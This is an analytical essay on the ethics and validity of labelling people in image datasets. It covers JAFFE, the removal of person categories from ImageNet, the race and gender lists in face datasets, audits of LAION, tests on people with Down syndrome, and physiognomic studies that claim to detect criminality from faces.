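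Lyons is right about JAFFE's origin. The dataset was not made to help machines label emotions, although Crawford and Paglen state that it was. Its makers described the expressions as posed and measured only how observers saw them, yet Crawford and Paglen say they believed that faces reveal true emotional states. Using six expressions also does not commit anyone to the view that only six exist. Lyons points out that Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist Crawford and Paglen cite with approval, has run experiments with five expressions and a neutral face, and nobody concludes that she believes in only five emotions.

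The remaining claim is about how other people used the pictures. In 1997 the computer-vision researcher Zhengyou Zhang suggested training a neural network on them, and Lyons joined the project. Zhang wanted to announce that the network recognised expressions better than people did. Lyons objected that the comparison was unfair, because the network had learned from the requested poses and the human observers had never been told what those were. JAFFE then became a common benchmark for software that classifies expressions. Each file name contains a code for the pose, so a programmer could use the code as ground truth and ignore the six ratings. A classifier trained that way can give only seven answers, even if JAFFE's makers never thought the list was complete. Lyons accepts that uninformed users might misread the labels, and by 2007 he was warning publicly that classifying benchmark pictures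 is a different problem from recognising emotion.

Crawford and Paglen should have criticized those users or, as Lyons suggests, the companies that sold emotion-reading software. But Lyons goes too far when he compares JAFFE's role in the essay to that of Piltdown Man, the fossil hoax, because the evidence about ImageNet doesn't depend on JAFFE. He also says that he shares the essay's broader aims and that some datasets do embody doubtful ideas.

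### The faces on the gallery wall

Lyons's other complaint is about consent. In September 2019 Crawford and Paglen opened an exhibition called "Training Humans" at the Fondazione Prada in Milan, with more than a hundred JAFFE pictures. A second show followed at a Prada social event at Maxim's, a restaurant in Paris. The women in JAFFE had agreed to non-commercial scientific use, and nobody asked them about an art exhibition. Visitors' photographs of the display spread online. Getty Images offered for sale a picture that clearly showed one woman's face, and Lyons needed several days to get it withdrawn. He found another JAFFE face used as the icon of the essay's website, apparently for more than 11 months.

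The Fondazione Prada replied that the exhibition was non-commercial scientific research, which is hard to believe of a show that sold tickets and a catalogue. Crawford said in an interview that people who recognised themselves could ask to have their pictures removed. Lyons answers that consent has to come beforehand. The exhibition could be defended on the grounds that the public can hardly judge pictures it never sees, but this defence fits the photographs ImageNet's makers took from the web better than it fits JAFFE's, whose subjects had agreed to specific terms. Crawford and Paglen themselves criticise ImageNet's makers for using people's selfies and holiday pictures without their knowledge.

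This complaint seems fully justified. The editor of *AI & Society* came to a similar view of the journal's own version of Crawford and Paglen's essay, and in November 2021, five months after publishing it, removed one figure and replaced another over copyright and consent. Still, critics who mistreat the people in a dataset can be right about its categories.

### The repair: unsafe words and words that are hard to picture

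The ImageNet team began working on the person categories before Crawford and Paglen published their essay. Yang and colleagues date their project to autumn 2018 and submitted their paper in August 2019, a month before the essay appeared. Denton and colleagues nevertheless treat the removal of about half the pictures of people as a response to ImageNet Roulette, an app Crawford and Paglen had used to publicise the labels five days earlier. The app may have influenced when the team announced the removal, but it can't have prompted the work behind it.

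The team put every person category through two tests. In the first, twelve graduate students judged whether the words were safe. A category was unsafe if it was offensive in itself, such as a slur, or "sensitive", meaning that it could offend if applied wrongly. Under the instructions, sensitive categories included any classification by race, nationality, religion, politics, sex or sexual orientation, and any word with negative connotations, such as "thief". The students were told to ask, as a rule of thumb, whether they would like the label applied to them. They had to reject a category when in doubt, and to ignore whether a photograph could show it.

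The second test took up that question. Psychologists who study language use the term imageability for the ease with which a word calls up a mental picture. Crowd workers rated the remaining categories from 1 (very hard to picture) to 5 (very easy). To catch careless workers, the team mixed in up to 20 words whose answers it had fixed in advance, half of them at 5 ("skier", "bride") and half at 1 ("theist", "Utopian"). It then calculated each worker's error over the *n* such words that the worker had rated:

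error = √( (1/*n*) × Σ (rating − fixed answer)² )

The team discarded all ratings from anyone with an error of 2 or more. A worker who answered 3 every time would be off by 2 on each word, just enough to be excluded.

For each category, the team collected ratings until three consecutive ratings fell within one standard deviation of the mean of the earlier ones, which took 8.8 ratings on average. The median category scored 2.60. After looking through the results, the researchers set the threshold at 4, which "cashier" (4.20) met and "bookworm" (3.77) did not.

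| | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| All person categories | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, but scored below 4 | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Passed both tests | 158 | 133,697 |

About one category in eighteen passed both tests. The tests correspond roughly to two separate complaints, that categories are politically loaded and that labels assigned from photographs are invalid. "Orphan" failed as sensitive, although records can establish who is an orphan. The inoffensive "epidemiologist" failed because epidemiologists have no distinctive appearance.

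Imageability is a poor measure of whether a category can be seen in a photograph, as Yang and colleagues admit. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5 and "sister" 4.6, presumably because raters thought of their own, yet nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from any other woman or girl. These scores are slightly absurd, since the instructions for the safety test gave "Woman" as an example of a sensitive category. Unfamiliar words scored low, so "cotter", a Scottish peasant, got 1.70, while "peasant" got 3.36.

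The tests also did not remove the bias introduced by the search engines. The pictures under "mother" mostly show women holding children, and those under "beekeeper" mostly show people with bees, although beekeepers are still beekeepers when they are away from their bees. Yang and colleagues wonder whether "basketball player" should be replaced with something like "person interacting with a basketball", which describes the scene without making a claim about the person's identity. Labelling by what is visible remains a research topic, and is the subject of *Crowdsourcing of Real-world Image Annotation via Visual Properties* (2026).

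They also had workers record the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in 13,900 of the remaining pictures, to find out which groups were underrepresented. On average, workers labelled skin colour as "dark" in 6.2 per cent of the pictures in a category, but in 66.4 per cent of those for "rapper". The team decided against publishing these labels, because a wrong one could distress the person pictured. It proposed a website that would return a more balanced selection of pictures without showing their individual labels.

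### What deleting the words left in place

Crawford and Paglen had written in advance that deleting offensive terms would not fix the problem. Luccioni and Crawford (2024) later checked this in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*. Crawford is a party to the dispute, but many of their findings are counts.

Researchers looked at 65 models in a popular online library that were trained on the full ImageNet or a version of it. Only one used the cleaned version released in 2021, although 20 were newer than that release. Another 24 used the 2011 version, which the ImageNet website no longer offered, and 32 used a copy that Google had made of it. The old categories stayed in use after their removal because other people had copies.

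Some pictures from deleted categories also survived, because many images in ImageNet had more than one label and could remain under another. Luccioni and Crawford found 25,593 of these. The remaining labels were hardly better for the women pictured. Pictures once labelled "cover girl" were now under "G-string", and some from "lover" were under "bosom".

The 158 remaining categories include "friend" and "stranger", which depend on who is asking, and "president" and "ex-president", which depend on the date, as well as both "professor" and "assistant professor". The graduate students had judged the words, not the photographs. "Sleeper" is harmless as a word, but the category contains pictures of people asleep on trains and in parks who didn't know they were being photographed.

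(Luccioni and Crawford also complain that the repair never defines safety. That is a little unfair. The instructions say what makes a category unsafe, and Yang and colleagues warn that a "safe" label may still be impossible, useless or unethical to infer from a picture.)

Luccioni and Crawford's deepest objection is to what they call automated essentialism, the use of software to tell who someone is from visible features alone. On this view the repair fails in principle, because a person hanging out laundry is not necessarily a "washerwoman", and a woman holding a child may not be its mother. The argument is strong for labels like these and for any label about character. It is weaker for "skier" if the label means only that the person in the picture is skiing, since that makes no claim about who the person is the rest of the time. Luccioni and Crawford conclude that labelling people's identity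 from images without their consent is always wrong. The faults they found would support that conclusion only if every such label worked like "washerwoman", which they don't try to show.

The repair still means that a developer who downloads ImageNet from its official site today no longer gets a "loser" category. Yang and colleagues presented the repair as a first step and said that each stage of the work had revealed deeper problems.

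### The same words in other datasets

Other image collections also used WordNet's nouns as labels. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, call this the WordNet effect. They found racist slurs among the labels of Tiny Images, a collection of 79 million pictures. Its makers withdrew it after the press covered a draft of the paper. Prabhu and Birhane also found that a dataset from the Chinese company Tencent contained at least 315 of the 1,593 categories that the ImageNet team had rejected, including "bad person" and "mamma's boy".

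Prabhu and Birhane also examined ImageNet's competition subset, which most people had considered harmless. They searched it with software and then by eye, and found 62 pictures that were pornographic, voyeuristic or taken up women's skirts, under clothing labels such as "bikini" and "miniskirt". Using a face search engine, they connected some of the women to real names, including those of teachers and medical professionals. The label "miniskirt" may be accurate for such a picture, but the woman was wronged when it was taken and distributed, and revising the categories would not address that. None of the six large image collections they list contained any pictures used with the subject's consent.

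To count the men and women in ImageNet, they used DEX and another model that guesses gender from faces, and they acknowledge the awkwardness of relying on a practice they call scientifically flawed. Yang and colleagues had been in a similar position when they labelled skin colour to find out who was missing. Anyone measuring how a dataset treats groups of people has to sort its pictures into groups.

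### Who decides what a label means

Denton and colleagues examine the language of the ImageNet makers' papers and talks to ask how they came to think that ordinary people could settle such questions at a glance. The makers called the search results 10 per cent "accurate" and described the workers' task as "verification", as if each picture had one true label to be confirmed. In talks, Li cited small children, who recognise thousands of things without being taught. She also described an experiment in which people could say what was in a picture after seeing it for a fraction of a second, and remarked that the student whose answer she was quoting was "not special".

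If everyone sees the same thing in an image, it doesn't matter who labels it. ImageNet's makers accordingly reported neither what they paid the workers nor where most of them lived, and they settled disagreements by majority vote. This seems reasonable for apples, but for "snob" it means that the most common prejudice among the workers determines the label. Denton and colleagues read texts by researchers but none by workers, since few of those survive, so they can show how the makers imagined the job but not how the workers did it.

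In an earlier research agenda, *Bringing the People Back In* (2020), an overlapping group set out to learn how dataset makers explain their decisions and which routines govern annotation. Published papers are often a poor guide to either. Denton and colleagues cite several works to show that dataset makers often leave annotation work undocumented, including Miceli and colleagues' *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), which examines power among the people involved in annotation. Such concerns have since appeared in practical manuals, such as *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025).

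ImageNet's instructions, which are unusually well documented, suggest that whoever wrote them held most of the power. The original workers could reject a picture of a supposed kleptomaniac but not the category. The graduate students could reject categories, but the definition of "sensitive" they received had already settled the cases of race, religion and sex. The crowd workers who rated imageability had the least discretion on the test words. A worker who found it easy to picture a theist, perhaps because she thought of a nun, was counted as wrong, and enough answers like that would have got all her other ratings thrown out too.

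## Race and gender as fixed lists of labels

The ImageNet team told its graduate students to reject labels for race and sex as too sensitive. Other researchers have built face datasets with such labels as a main feature, including the well-known UTKFace, FairFace and Diversity in Faces, the last of which IBM researchers described in 2019. These three datasets handle race very differently but gender in much the same way.

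| | UTKFace | FairFace | Diversity in Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | White, Black, Asian, Indian, Others | White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern, Latino | No labels; 28 measurements of the face |
| Gender | Male, female | Male, female | Male, female; also a score from 0 to 1 |
| Faces | More than 20,000 | 108,501 | About 970,000 |

### The race lists and the US census

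UTKFace puts a man from Mexico City and a woman from Baghdad in the same category, "Others". FairFace would label him Latino and her Middle Eastern, if its annotators thought they looked that way.

Researchers who use UTKFace also alter its list. *Reducing Racial Bias in Facial Age Prediction using Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) renames White as "Caucasian" and Black as "African", although the codes don't indicate where anyone comes from. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) names four race groups and omits "Others". *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) reduces the five codes to two, with 10,078 white faces and 13,627 non-white ones. Depending on the paper, the 1,692 people coded "Others" are a separate group, left out, or counted as non-white. *Exploring Vision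 Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) still uses the five codes to test a vision-language model.

Kärkkäinen and Joo, who created FairFace, attribute a list of six groups to the US Census Bureau: White, Black, Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander, Native American, and Latino. They kept only Black and Latino unchanged in their own list of seven. They created the other five categories by splitting Asian into three and separating Middle Eastern from what they call "Western White".

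FairFace treats Latino as a race on the grounds that people can judge it from a face, but this fits poorly with the paper's own definitions. It defines race by physical traits and ethnicity by cultural similarity, and it mentions that an Asian immigrant in Latin America can be ethnically Latino. A Peruvian of Japanese descent is Latino by culture, but annotators who saw only her photograph would probably call her East Asian. "Latino" in FairFace therefore means something like "looks the way the annotators expect Latinos to look".

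Kärkkäinen and Joo dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they had too few photographs, but their search method probably made the shortage worse. They labelled 7,125 random faces from a Flickr collection, estimated the racial mix of each country's pictures, and then adjusted how many they took from each country. Once they had enough white faces, they stopped taking pictures from Europe and the United States, where most Native Americans and native Hawaiians live. Kärkkäinen and Joo call it "a strong form of discrimination" to leave major groups such as Southeast Asians out of datasets, which raises the question of how large a group must be to count as major.

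### Diversity in Faces

In *Diversity in Faces* (2019), Merler, Ratha and colleagues at IBM wanted to describe how faces vary without relying on a few categories. They used software to find 68 points on each face and derived 19 anatomical landmarks from them, such as the corners of the eyes. They then computed eight distances, twelve "areas" (actually heights and widths) and eight ratios, such as the width of the nose divided by its height. These are skull measures only in a loose sense, because the software worked from photographs.

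Diversity in Faces has no race annotations, but its measures were still connected to race. They came from manuals of anthropometry, including a 2005 study of faces in "various ethnic groups/races", and Merler and colleagues justified them partly on the ground that skin colour alone predicts race poorly. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* wrongly lists Diversity in Faces among the face datasets with race annotations.

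Categories also came back in the analysis. To report how varied the faces were, Merler and colleagues divided each measure into bins and computed Shannon's diversity index, where *p*ᵢ is the share of faces in bin *i*:

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

The number e^H is how many equally common groups would give the same diversity. For the measurements of the face, H was about 1.78, which Merler and colleagues translate into six classes. But their published scores imply that they had used six bins. Six equally full bins always give an H of ln 6, or about 1.79, so the six classes reflect the number of bins they used.

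The same thing happened with gender. DEX, the model that had helped to label UTKFace, gave each face a gender score between 0 and 1. Sorted into six bins, the scores yielded 4.4 classes, "possibly reflecting the presence of sub-classes". A simpler explanation is that many of the scores were uncertain predictions. Labels from human annotators, who could answer only "male" or "female", yielded two classes.

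### Comparing racial categories across datasets

Two datasets can both have a category called "White" and apply it to different people. To check for this, Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, trained a classifier on each dataset and treated it as a stand-in for the rules that dataset's annotators had followed. If the classifiers label the same face differently, the rules probably differ.

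They used FairFace and three other datasets from fairness research, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW, and reduced the racial categories in all four to White, Black, Asian and South Asian. For FairFace, this meant merging East and Southeast Asians and dropping the Latino and Middle Eastern categories. They trained each classifier on 80 per cent of its dataset. The table shows how often it matched the labels on the remaining faces and on the other datasets.

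| Trained on | Own dataset | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| RFW | 93.0% | 80.8% |

Random guessing among four categories would be right about a quarter of the time, so the annotators of all four datasets clearly had a good deal in common. Still, every classifier was less accurate on the other datasets than on its own. The BFW classifier's accuracy fell by 18 points, perhaps because the dataset's 20,000 pictures show only 800 people.

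A classifier might do worse on another dataset because the annotators followed different rules, or because the dataset contained kinds of faces that were missing from its training data. To find out which, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which works like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters. On average, three classifiers from the same dataset agreed with each other more than four classifiers from different datasets did, even though each of the three was trained on only a third as much data. LAOFIW's classifiers were an exception. On FairFace's faces, for example, the average kappa was 0.596 for classifiers from the same dataset and 0.549 for classifiers from different datasets. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets' labeling rules conflict.

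That conclusion is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it. Classifiers trained on parts of one dataset share its annotators and its source of photographs, so they have probably missed the same kinds of faces. The differences were also small, between 3 and 9 per cent.

The classifiers agreed least about faces labelled White. Average kappa was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.645 for South Asian and 0.615 for White, and it fell to 0.44 for the White faces in FairFace. Khan and Fu cite research in which human observers, by contrast, are less consistent about faces that are neither white nor Black.

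Odd photographs alone don't explain the disagreement. BFW and RFW contain several pictures of each person, so Khan and Fu could pool the predictions for each person. Someone with 25 pictures received 100 predictions from the four classifiers, and if 90 of them were "White", the person scored 0.9. Many people scored low, which means the classifiers kept disagreeing about them from one picture to the next.

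#### What the disagreements suggest about stereotypes

Khan and Fu suspected that the high agreement on Black and Asian faces came from a narrow idea of who belongs in those categories. They collected 298 photographs of people from eight ethnic groups, two from each region the categories are supposed to cover, and measured how well the four classifiers agreed.

| Region | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
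|---|---|---|
| Europe | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
| Africa | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| East and Southeast Asia | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |
| South Asia | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |

In every region the classifiers labelled one group much more consistently than the other. They were also most likely to agree that a person labelled White was white if that person was blond. Khan and Fu infer that each category has a typical member and that people who don't resemble it get inconsistent labels. They suggest that the datasets lean towards pictures from the United States, where most of the African diaspora has roots in West or Central Africa, and that few Ethiopians therefore appear under "Black".

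Khan and Fu write that low agreement would make the categories unreliable, and that extreme agreement "could be likewise troubling" because it might indicate stereotyping. One might object that almost any result would then have supported their argument. The results for ethnic groups answer this objection, because the classifiers could have been as consistent about Ethiopians as about Gambians but were less so.

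The sample is small (27 to 49 faces per group), and some pictures came from festivals and travel photographers, who may prefer people with a certain look. Part of the pattern can also be explained without prejudice. Blond hair is uncommon outside northern Europe, as Khan and Fu note, so it is evidence for the label "White". But whether the pattern is a stereotype or a regularity, an Ethiopian can learn little about how well a system will work for her from its accuracy on the "Black" faces in such a dataset.

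Khan and Fu also argue that no wording of these categories would be consistent. "South Asian" seems to refer to a place, and that place includes northeastern India, where many people look East Asian to outsiders. Any definition of the label must therefore contradict either its name or how annotators use it. The common list of four also has no obvious place for Indigenous Americans, most people in the Middle East and North Africa, or anyone of mixed race.

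### Two genders

Race lists vary, but gender lists nearly always have two entries. Merler and colleagues warn that "an incomplete system of categorization" of gender can make face recognition unfair, but they still ask their annotators to choose between male and female.

Os Keyes argued in *The Misgendering Machines* (2018) that research on automatic gender recognition rests on an idea of gender that leaves trans people out. For *How Computers See Gender* (2019), Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker tested commercial services and found that they did worse on trans people than on others and never classified non-binary people correctly. Rondina, Vinci and colleagues cite both works in *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) and add that a binary list of genders builds particular values and beliefs into the software.

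The errors on trans and non-binary people have different causes. If software labels a trans man female, the correct label was available, so training it on more pictures of trans men might help. If it labels a non-binary person female, there was no correct label to choose. Adding a third option would not solve this by itself, because an annotator would still have to decide from a photograph who is non-binary, which cannot be determined from a face.

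Accuracy scores don't reveal the second problem, because in a test set with two gender labels, each non-binary person has one of those labels, and software that assigns the same one is scored as correct.

It is also unclear what these systems measure. Rondina and colleagues cite research on commercial services which found that lips, eyes, cheeks and make-up affected the result more than skin or hair length. A woman's label may therefore depend partly on her make-up.

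### Two commercial systems and people with Down syndrome

Rondina and colleagues tested software on a group that neither race lists nor gender lists mention. They collected 200 pictures of people with Down syndrome and 200 of people without it, half of them male and half female in each group. They ran these through Amazon's Rekognition and a service from the company Clarifai. (They presented the work at a 2023 conference and posted it in 2025, so the software was not new.)

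Each system classified 85 of the 100 boys and men with Down syndrome as male, compared with 94 (Amazon) and 97 (Clarifai) of the 100 in the comparison group. Amazon's system made no mistakes about the women and girls with Down syndrome, but about 5 per cent of its answers for the boys and men with Down syndrome were wrong despite a confidence score of at least 99 per cent, the threshold Amazon recommends for sensitive uses.

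Clarifai's and Amazon's systems both underestimated the ages of people in their twenties more often for those with Down syndrome than for those in the comparison group. Of 51 people with Down syndrome in their twenties, Clarifai's system put 17 in an age range below 20 and Amazon's put 15 there. For 25 people of the same age in the comparison group, the numbers were 2 and 3. Overall accuracy across all ages was similar for the two groups. Clarifai's system chose the right age range for 48 per cent of the people with Down syndrome and 49 per cent of the others, and Amazon's did slightly better on people with Down syndrome.

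The gender result is less secure than the age result. All the misclassified males with Down syndrome were children or adolescents, whose gender is probably harder to tell from a face in any group. Of the people with Down syndrome whose age was known, 32 per cent were under 20, compared with 20 per cent of the comparison group. Rondina and colleagues also chose good-quality pictures for the comparison group. These pictures came from UTKFace, so their "correct" ages and genders are partly DEX's estimates.

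Clarifai's software also attached descriptive words to the pictures. Across both groups, it gave 316 labels about appearance to women and girls and 135 to men and boys. It used "sexy" only for people it had classified as female.

### Why auditors need groups

The best argument for keeping labels of race and gender is that nobody can find a gap between groups without first sorting people into them. A system that is right about 90 per cent of all faces could be equally accurate for every group, or, with four groups of equal size, it could be right about 99 per cent of the faces in three of them and 63 per cent in the fourth.

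Kärkkäinen and Joo measure such gaps by comparing the system's accuracy for every pair of groups and taking the largest value of

ln(accuracy for one group / accuracy for the other)

This is 0 if the system is equally accurate for all groups, and ln(0.99/0.63), or about 0.45, in the uneven example. It can't be calculated without group labels.

*Gender Shades* (2018), an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made this argument famous. They assembled 1,270 official portraits of members of parliament from six countries, and a dermatologist assigned each a skin type on a six-point scale. The commercial gender classifiers they tested misclassified darker-skinned women most often.

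Labels also help engineers fix the problems an audit finds. Kärkkäinen and Joo trained gender classifiers on several datasets and tested them on new photographs. One of the datasets, FairFace, has a similar number of faces from each race. The accuracy of the classifier trained on it differed by less than one percentage point between men and women and between white and non-white people. The worst of the other classifiers had a gap of 32 points between men and women. Kärkkäinen and Joo needed race labels to balance FairFace by race, and they added "for Bias Measurement and Mitigation" to the paper's title when they published the final version in 2021.

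This is a strong case for sorting people into groups, but a weaker one for using any particular list of groups. *Gender Shades* used skin types and did not need racial categories. It used only two genders, so it could not show how the software treated people who are neither. Even a careful audit by race and gender would have missed the gap that Rondina and colleagues found, because an audit can clear a system only for the groups it compares.

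### Two audits of the LAION images

LAION's datasets contain hundreds of millions or billions of captioned web images, which developers use to train image generators and models like CLIP. The images come without race or gender labels, and there are too many to label by hand, so researchers who want to know who appears in them have used software to assign the labels. The case for labels is harder to make in these audits, because a machine assigns the same categories that the auditors examine.

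Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled nearly 200 million pictured people. They took their race categories from earlier datasets, including FairFace, and used FairFace's seven under slightly different names, plus "unclear". They concede that mixing race with ethnicity in this way is "inherently inconsistent" and say they did it to match earlier work. Like FairFace, their audit therefore had no category for Native Americans or Pacific Islanders.

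To make the labels, Girrbach and colleagues first searched the captions for countries and other terms associated with each race. They had three vision-language models label a million of the resulting pictures per race and kept only those on which all three agreed. They then trained a classifier on a selection of these pictures and used it to label everyone. The classifier matched 87.4 per cent of the race labels in its test set, but that set also contained only pictures on which the three models had agreed, so it must have been easier to label than pictures from the web at large.

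In a more informative check, two people labelled 648 of the images. Agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.638 between a person and the classifier and was 0.654 between the two people. The classifier thus agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other, but this partly reflects how inconsistent the human labels were. Annotators often disagreed over who was East Asian and who was Southeast Asian, a distinction that FairFace's makers had introduced because the groups "look clearly distinct".

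The audit found that people labelled Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related words in the caption about three times as often as their share of the dataset would predict. People labelled Black appeared with such words 51 per cent more often than expected, and white and East Asian people 22 per cent less often. Defenders of labels have this kind of finding in mind. However, the classifier had learned to recognise people as "Middle Eastern" from pictures whose captions mentioned related countries and terms. If many of those were news photographs of wars, it may have learned to associate the label with uniforms or weapons, and some of the link with crime words would then come from the method.

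The gender labels passed a better test. Girrbach and colleagues took more than 2,000 words for social roles and occupations, such as "sailor", and used the labels to calculate how often the matching pictures showed women. They then measured how strongly CLIP models trained on the same data associated each word with women or men. The share of women in the pictures accounted for 57 to 71 per cent of the variation in the models' associations, depending on the pictures used for the comparison. So the labels captured something that affects how models behave, even if many individual labels are wrong. The equivalent results for race were inconclusive, because too few pictures of people who weren't white had captions containing the relevant words.

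Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, examined 79,902 faces from a larger LAION collection with two existing tools, a FairFace classifier and DeepFace. Both tools labelled 50 to 60 per cent of the faces as white and more faces as male than female. But FairFace put the male share at 57 to 61 per cent, while DeepFace put it above 70. The audit's margin of error of about half a percentage point covers only sampling error, and the choice of tool changed the male share by around ten points.

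The tools gave conflicting results for smaller groups. FairFace's classifier labeled more faces as Middle Eastern and fewer as Asian than DeepFace did. Black women appeared underrepresented with DeepFace's labels but slightly overrepresented with those from FairFace's classifier.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues describe the tools as independent and treat their agreement as a sign that the imbalances are real, though they allow that both tools may share biases. The tools probably do share some. In the blog post *Race and Ethnicity Prediction in Keras*, DeepFace's developer describes building a race classifier from the combined labels of FairFace and UTKFace. If DeepFace's race labels come from that work, the audit partly compared FairFace with itself.

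What counts as a balanced dataset also depends on the list of labels. After merging two Asian groups, the auditors had six races, so they compared each group's share with one sixth. With UTKFace's five codes, the target would have been one fifth. Neither target reflects how many people belong to each group, and Dominguez-Catena and colleagues acknowledge that equal shares are not always the fairest mix.

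The broad conclusions hold despite these problems, because no likely error in the tools would reduce a white majority of 50 to 60 per cent to one sixth. The details are unreliable, however, and whether an audit finds that Black women are underrepresented depends largely on the software it uses.

### Automated essentialism and perceived race

Some critics would object to these audits even if every label were accurate. Luccioni and Crawford, who accused ImageNet's makers of automated essentialism, regard race and gender as the most obvious cases of it. They argue that such labelling assumes "fixed, essential, and visible attributes" by which a central authority can define who someone is, and that it deprives people of the right to define themselves. They also quote Os Keyes and colleagues, who argue that these systems make one conventional view of identity seem natural rather than discovering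 the truth about it.

Defenders answer that people discriminate based on perceived race. A landlord who turns a woman away because he takes her for an Arab has discriminated against her even if she is Sicilian, and an audit that relied on her own description of her race would miss it. Khan and Fu, themselves critics of racial categories, report this argument from Alex Hanna and colleagues, who hold that researchers cannot ignore racial categories because people suffer because of the ones others put them in. Girrbach and colleagues defend their audit similarly. They say their labels record "perceived appearance, not true identity", and that they study race as a set of stereotypes because AI models have clearly learned those stereotypes.

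This answers the charge of essentialism well, since a label for how someone looks to others makes no claim about what she is. But it justifies only labels that record the perceptions of people who might discriminate. The Sicilian woman is affected by how the landlord sees her, but FairFace's labels record how workers on Mechanical Turk see people. Khan and Fu point out that a person who is Black in the United States may not be Black in Brazil.

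People who reuse the labels also tend to drop the word "perceived". AICIP, which distributes UTKFace, calls the dataset's race labels "ground truth". A classifier trained on such labels for an audit can just as easily sort job applicants or shoppers, and nothing in its output shows that the race it assigns is an impression. Girrbach and colleagues seem to take this risk seriously, since they release their race labels and classifier only on request and rule out surveillance and profiling. Khan and Fu also cite Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes's worry that using racial categories, even for fairness, can entrench them.

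The defence is incomplete for gender. Someone may mistreat a trans woman because he takes her for a man or because he takes her for a woman, and an auditor can record either case with two labels for perceived gender. But someone may also mistreat her because he perceives that she is trans, and the auditor cannot record that with only those two labels.

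## Character, crime and sexuality as labels for faces

People judge strangers' faces as "criminal", "gay" or "trustworthy", just as they judge strangers' race. But many researchers who trained software on such labels wanted to learn something about the people pictured, and whether they succeeded depends on where the labels came from.

The same word can name a trait that observers ascribe to someone, an entry in a record, or a fact about the person.

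| Word | Observers' impression | Record | Fact about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Strangers think he looks like one | An arrest, a wanted notice or a conviction | He has broken the law |
| Gay | Strangers guess that she is | Her dating profile says she is looking for women | She is attracted to women |
| Trustworthy | Strangers give his face a high rating | He repaid his last three loans | He keeps his promises |
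| Conservative | Strangers guess that she is | Her answers to a questionnaire | She holds conservative views |

An apparent trait is one that observers ascribe to a person from appearance. According to *First Impressions* (2018), a survey of software that judges personality from images and video, researchers in that field expect their programs to predict the traits that observers attribute to a person, not the person's actual traits. Such impressions are worth studying even if they are wrong, because they affect who gets hired. They also depend partly on the picture. The survey cites work by Todorov and Porter, who found that ratings of the same person changed from one photograph to another.

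A record is better evidence about the person, but its quality varies. Police records are incomplete and sometimes wrong, while few people lie on a dating site about which sex they want to meet.

### Physiognomy before machine learning

Physiognomy is the practice of inferring character from the face or body. According to *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?* (Spanton and Guest, 2022), Greek writers first formalised it in the fifth century BCE, and it became very popular in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Cesare Lombroso, the nineteenth-century founder of criminal anthropology, held that criminal behaviour was biologically determined. He also thought that different kinds of criminal had different features, and he described the faces of arsonists.

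Francis Galton tried to find the criminal face by blending photographs of many convicts into one. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) recounts that his composites looked like ordinary people. Galton then argued that they showed the criminal type before a life of crime had marked its features. This explanation let him keep his theory whether the composites looked brutal or ordinary.

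Nazi officials used measurements of skulls and noses to sort people by race. After the war, critics labelled physiognomy a pseudoscience, but experiments in it continued. *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism* (2019) mentions a 1962 study that claimed to have replicated Galton's process. Some later researchers said they were studying stereotypes, while others argued that evolution had favoured people who could judge strangers quickly. No stable, accepted theory of why faces should reveal character ever emerged, and the paper argues that this absence has allowed the experiments to continue. Machine learning suits such research because training a classifier requires no such theory.

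Santo reports that Luke Stark and Jevan Hutson use the term "physiognomic AI" for software that infers a person's character, capabilities, protected status or future from physical or behavioural characteristics, and that they want governments to ban it.

### "Criminal" faces and where the photographs came from

In 2016 two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, reported that software could tell criminals from other people by their faces. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) reprints the study with a reply to its many critics.

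Wu and Zhang collected ID photographs of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55, none with facial hair or scars. The pictures of the 1,126 non-criminals came from the internet. Of the 730 criminals, 330 were wanted suspects whose pictures the police had published, and a city police department supplied the rest. (The study's figures of 235 violent and 536 non-violent offenders add up to 771, not 730.) Wu and Zhang cropped every picture to the face and upper neck, shrank it to 80 by 80 pixels and trained four kinds of classifier. The best, a neural network, was right 89.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.7 per cent for calling everyone a non-criminal.

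The labels came from police records. Wu and Zhang describe the criminals as convicted, but a wanted notice does not show that someone has been convicted, and they later conceded that treating convictions as ground truth was "a serious oversight". In the same reply, they said their only motive was to learn whether machines can form humanlike first impressions. Answering that question would have required labels from people who had looked at the faces. In the original study, they had presented the lack of such labels as a strength, calling their method "free of any biases of subjective judgments of human observers".

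The main confound is the source of the photographs. All the criminals' pictures were government ID portraits, while organisations such as law firms and estate agents had taken most of the others for their websites. In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) point out that any consistent difference between the two sources matches the labels exactly, so a neural network will use it.

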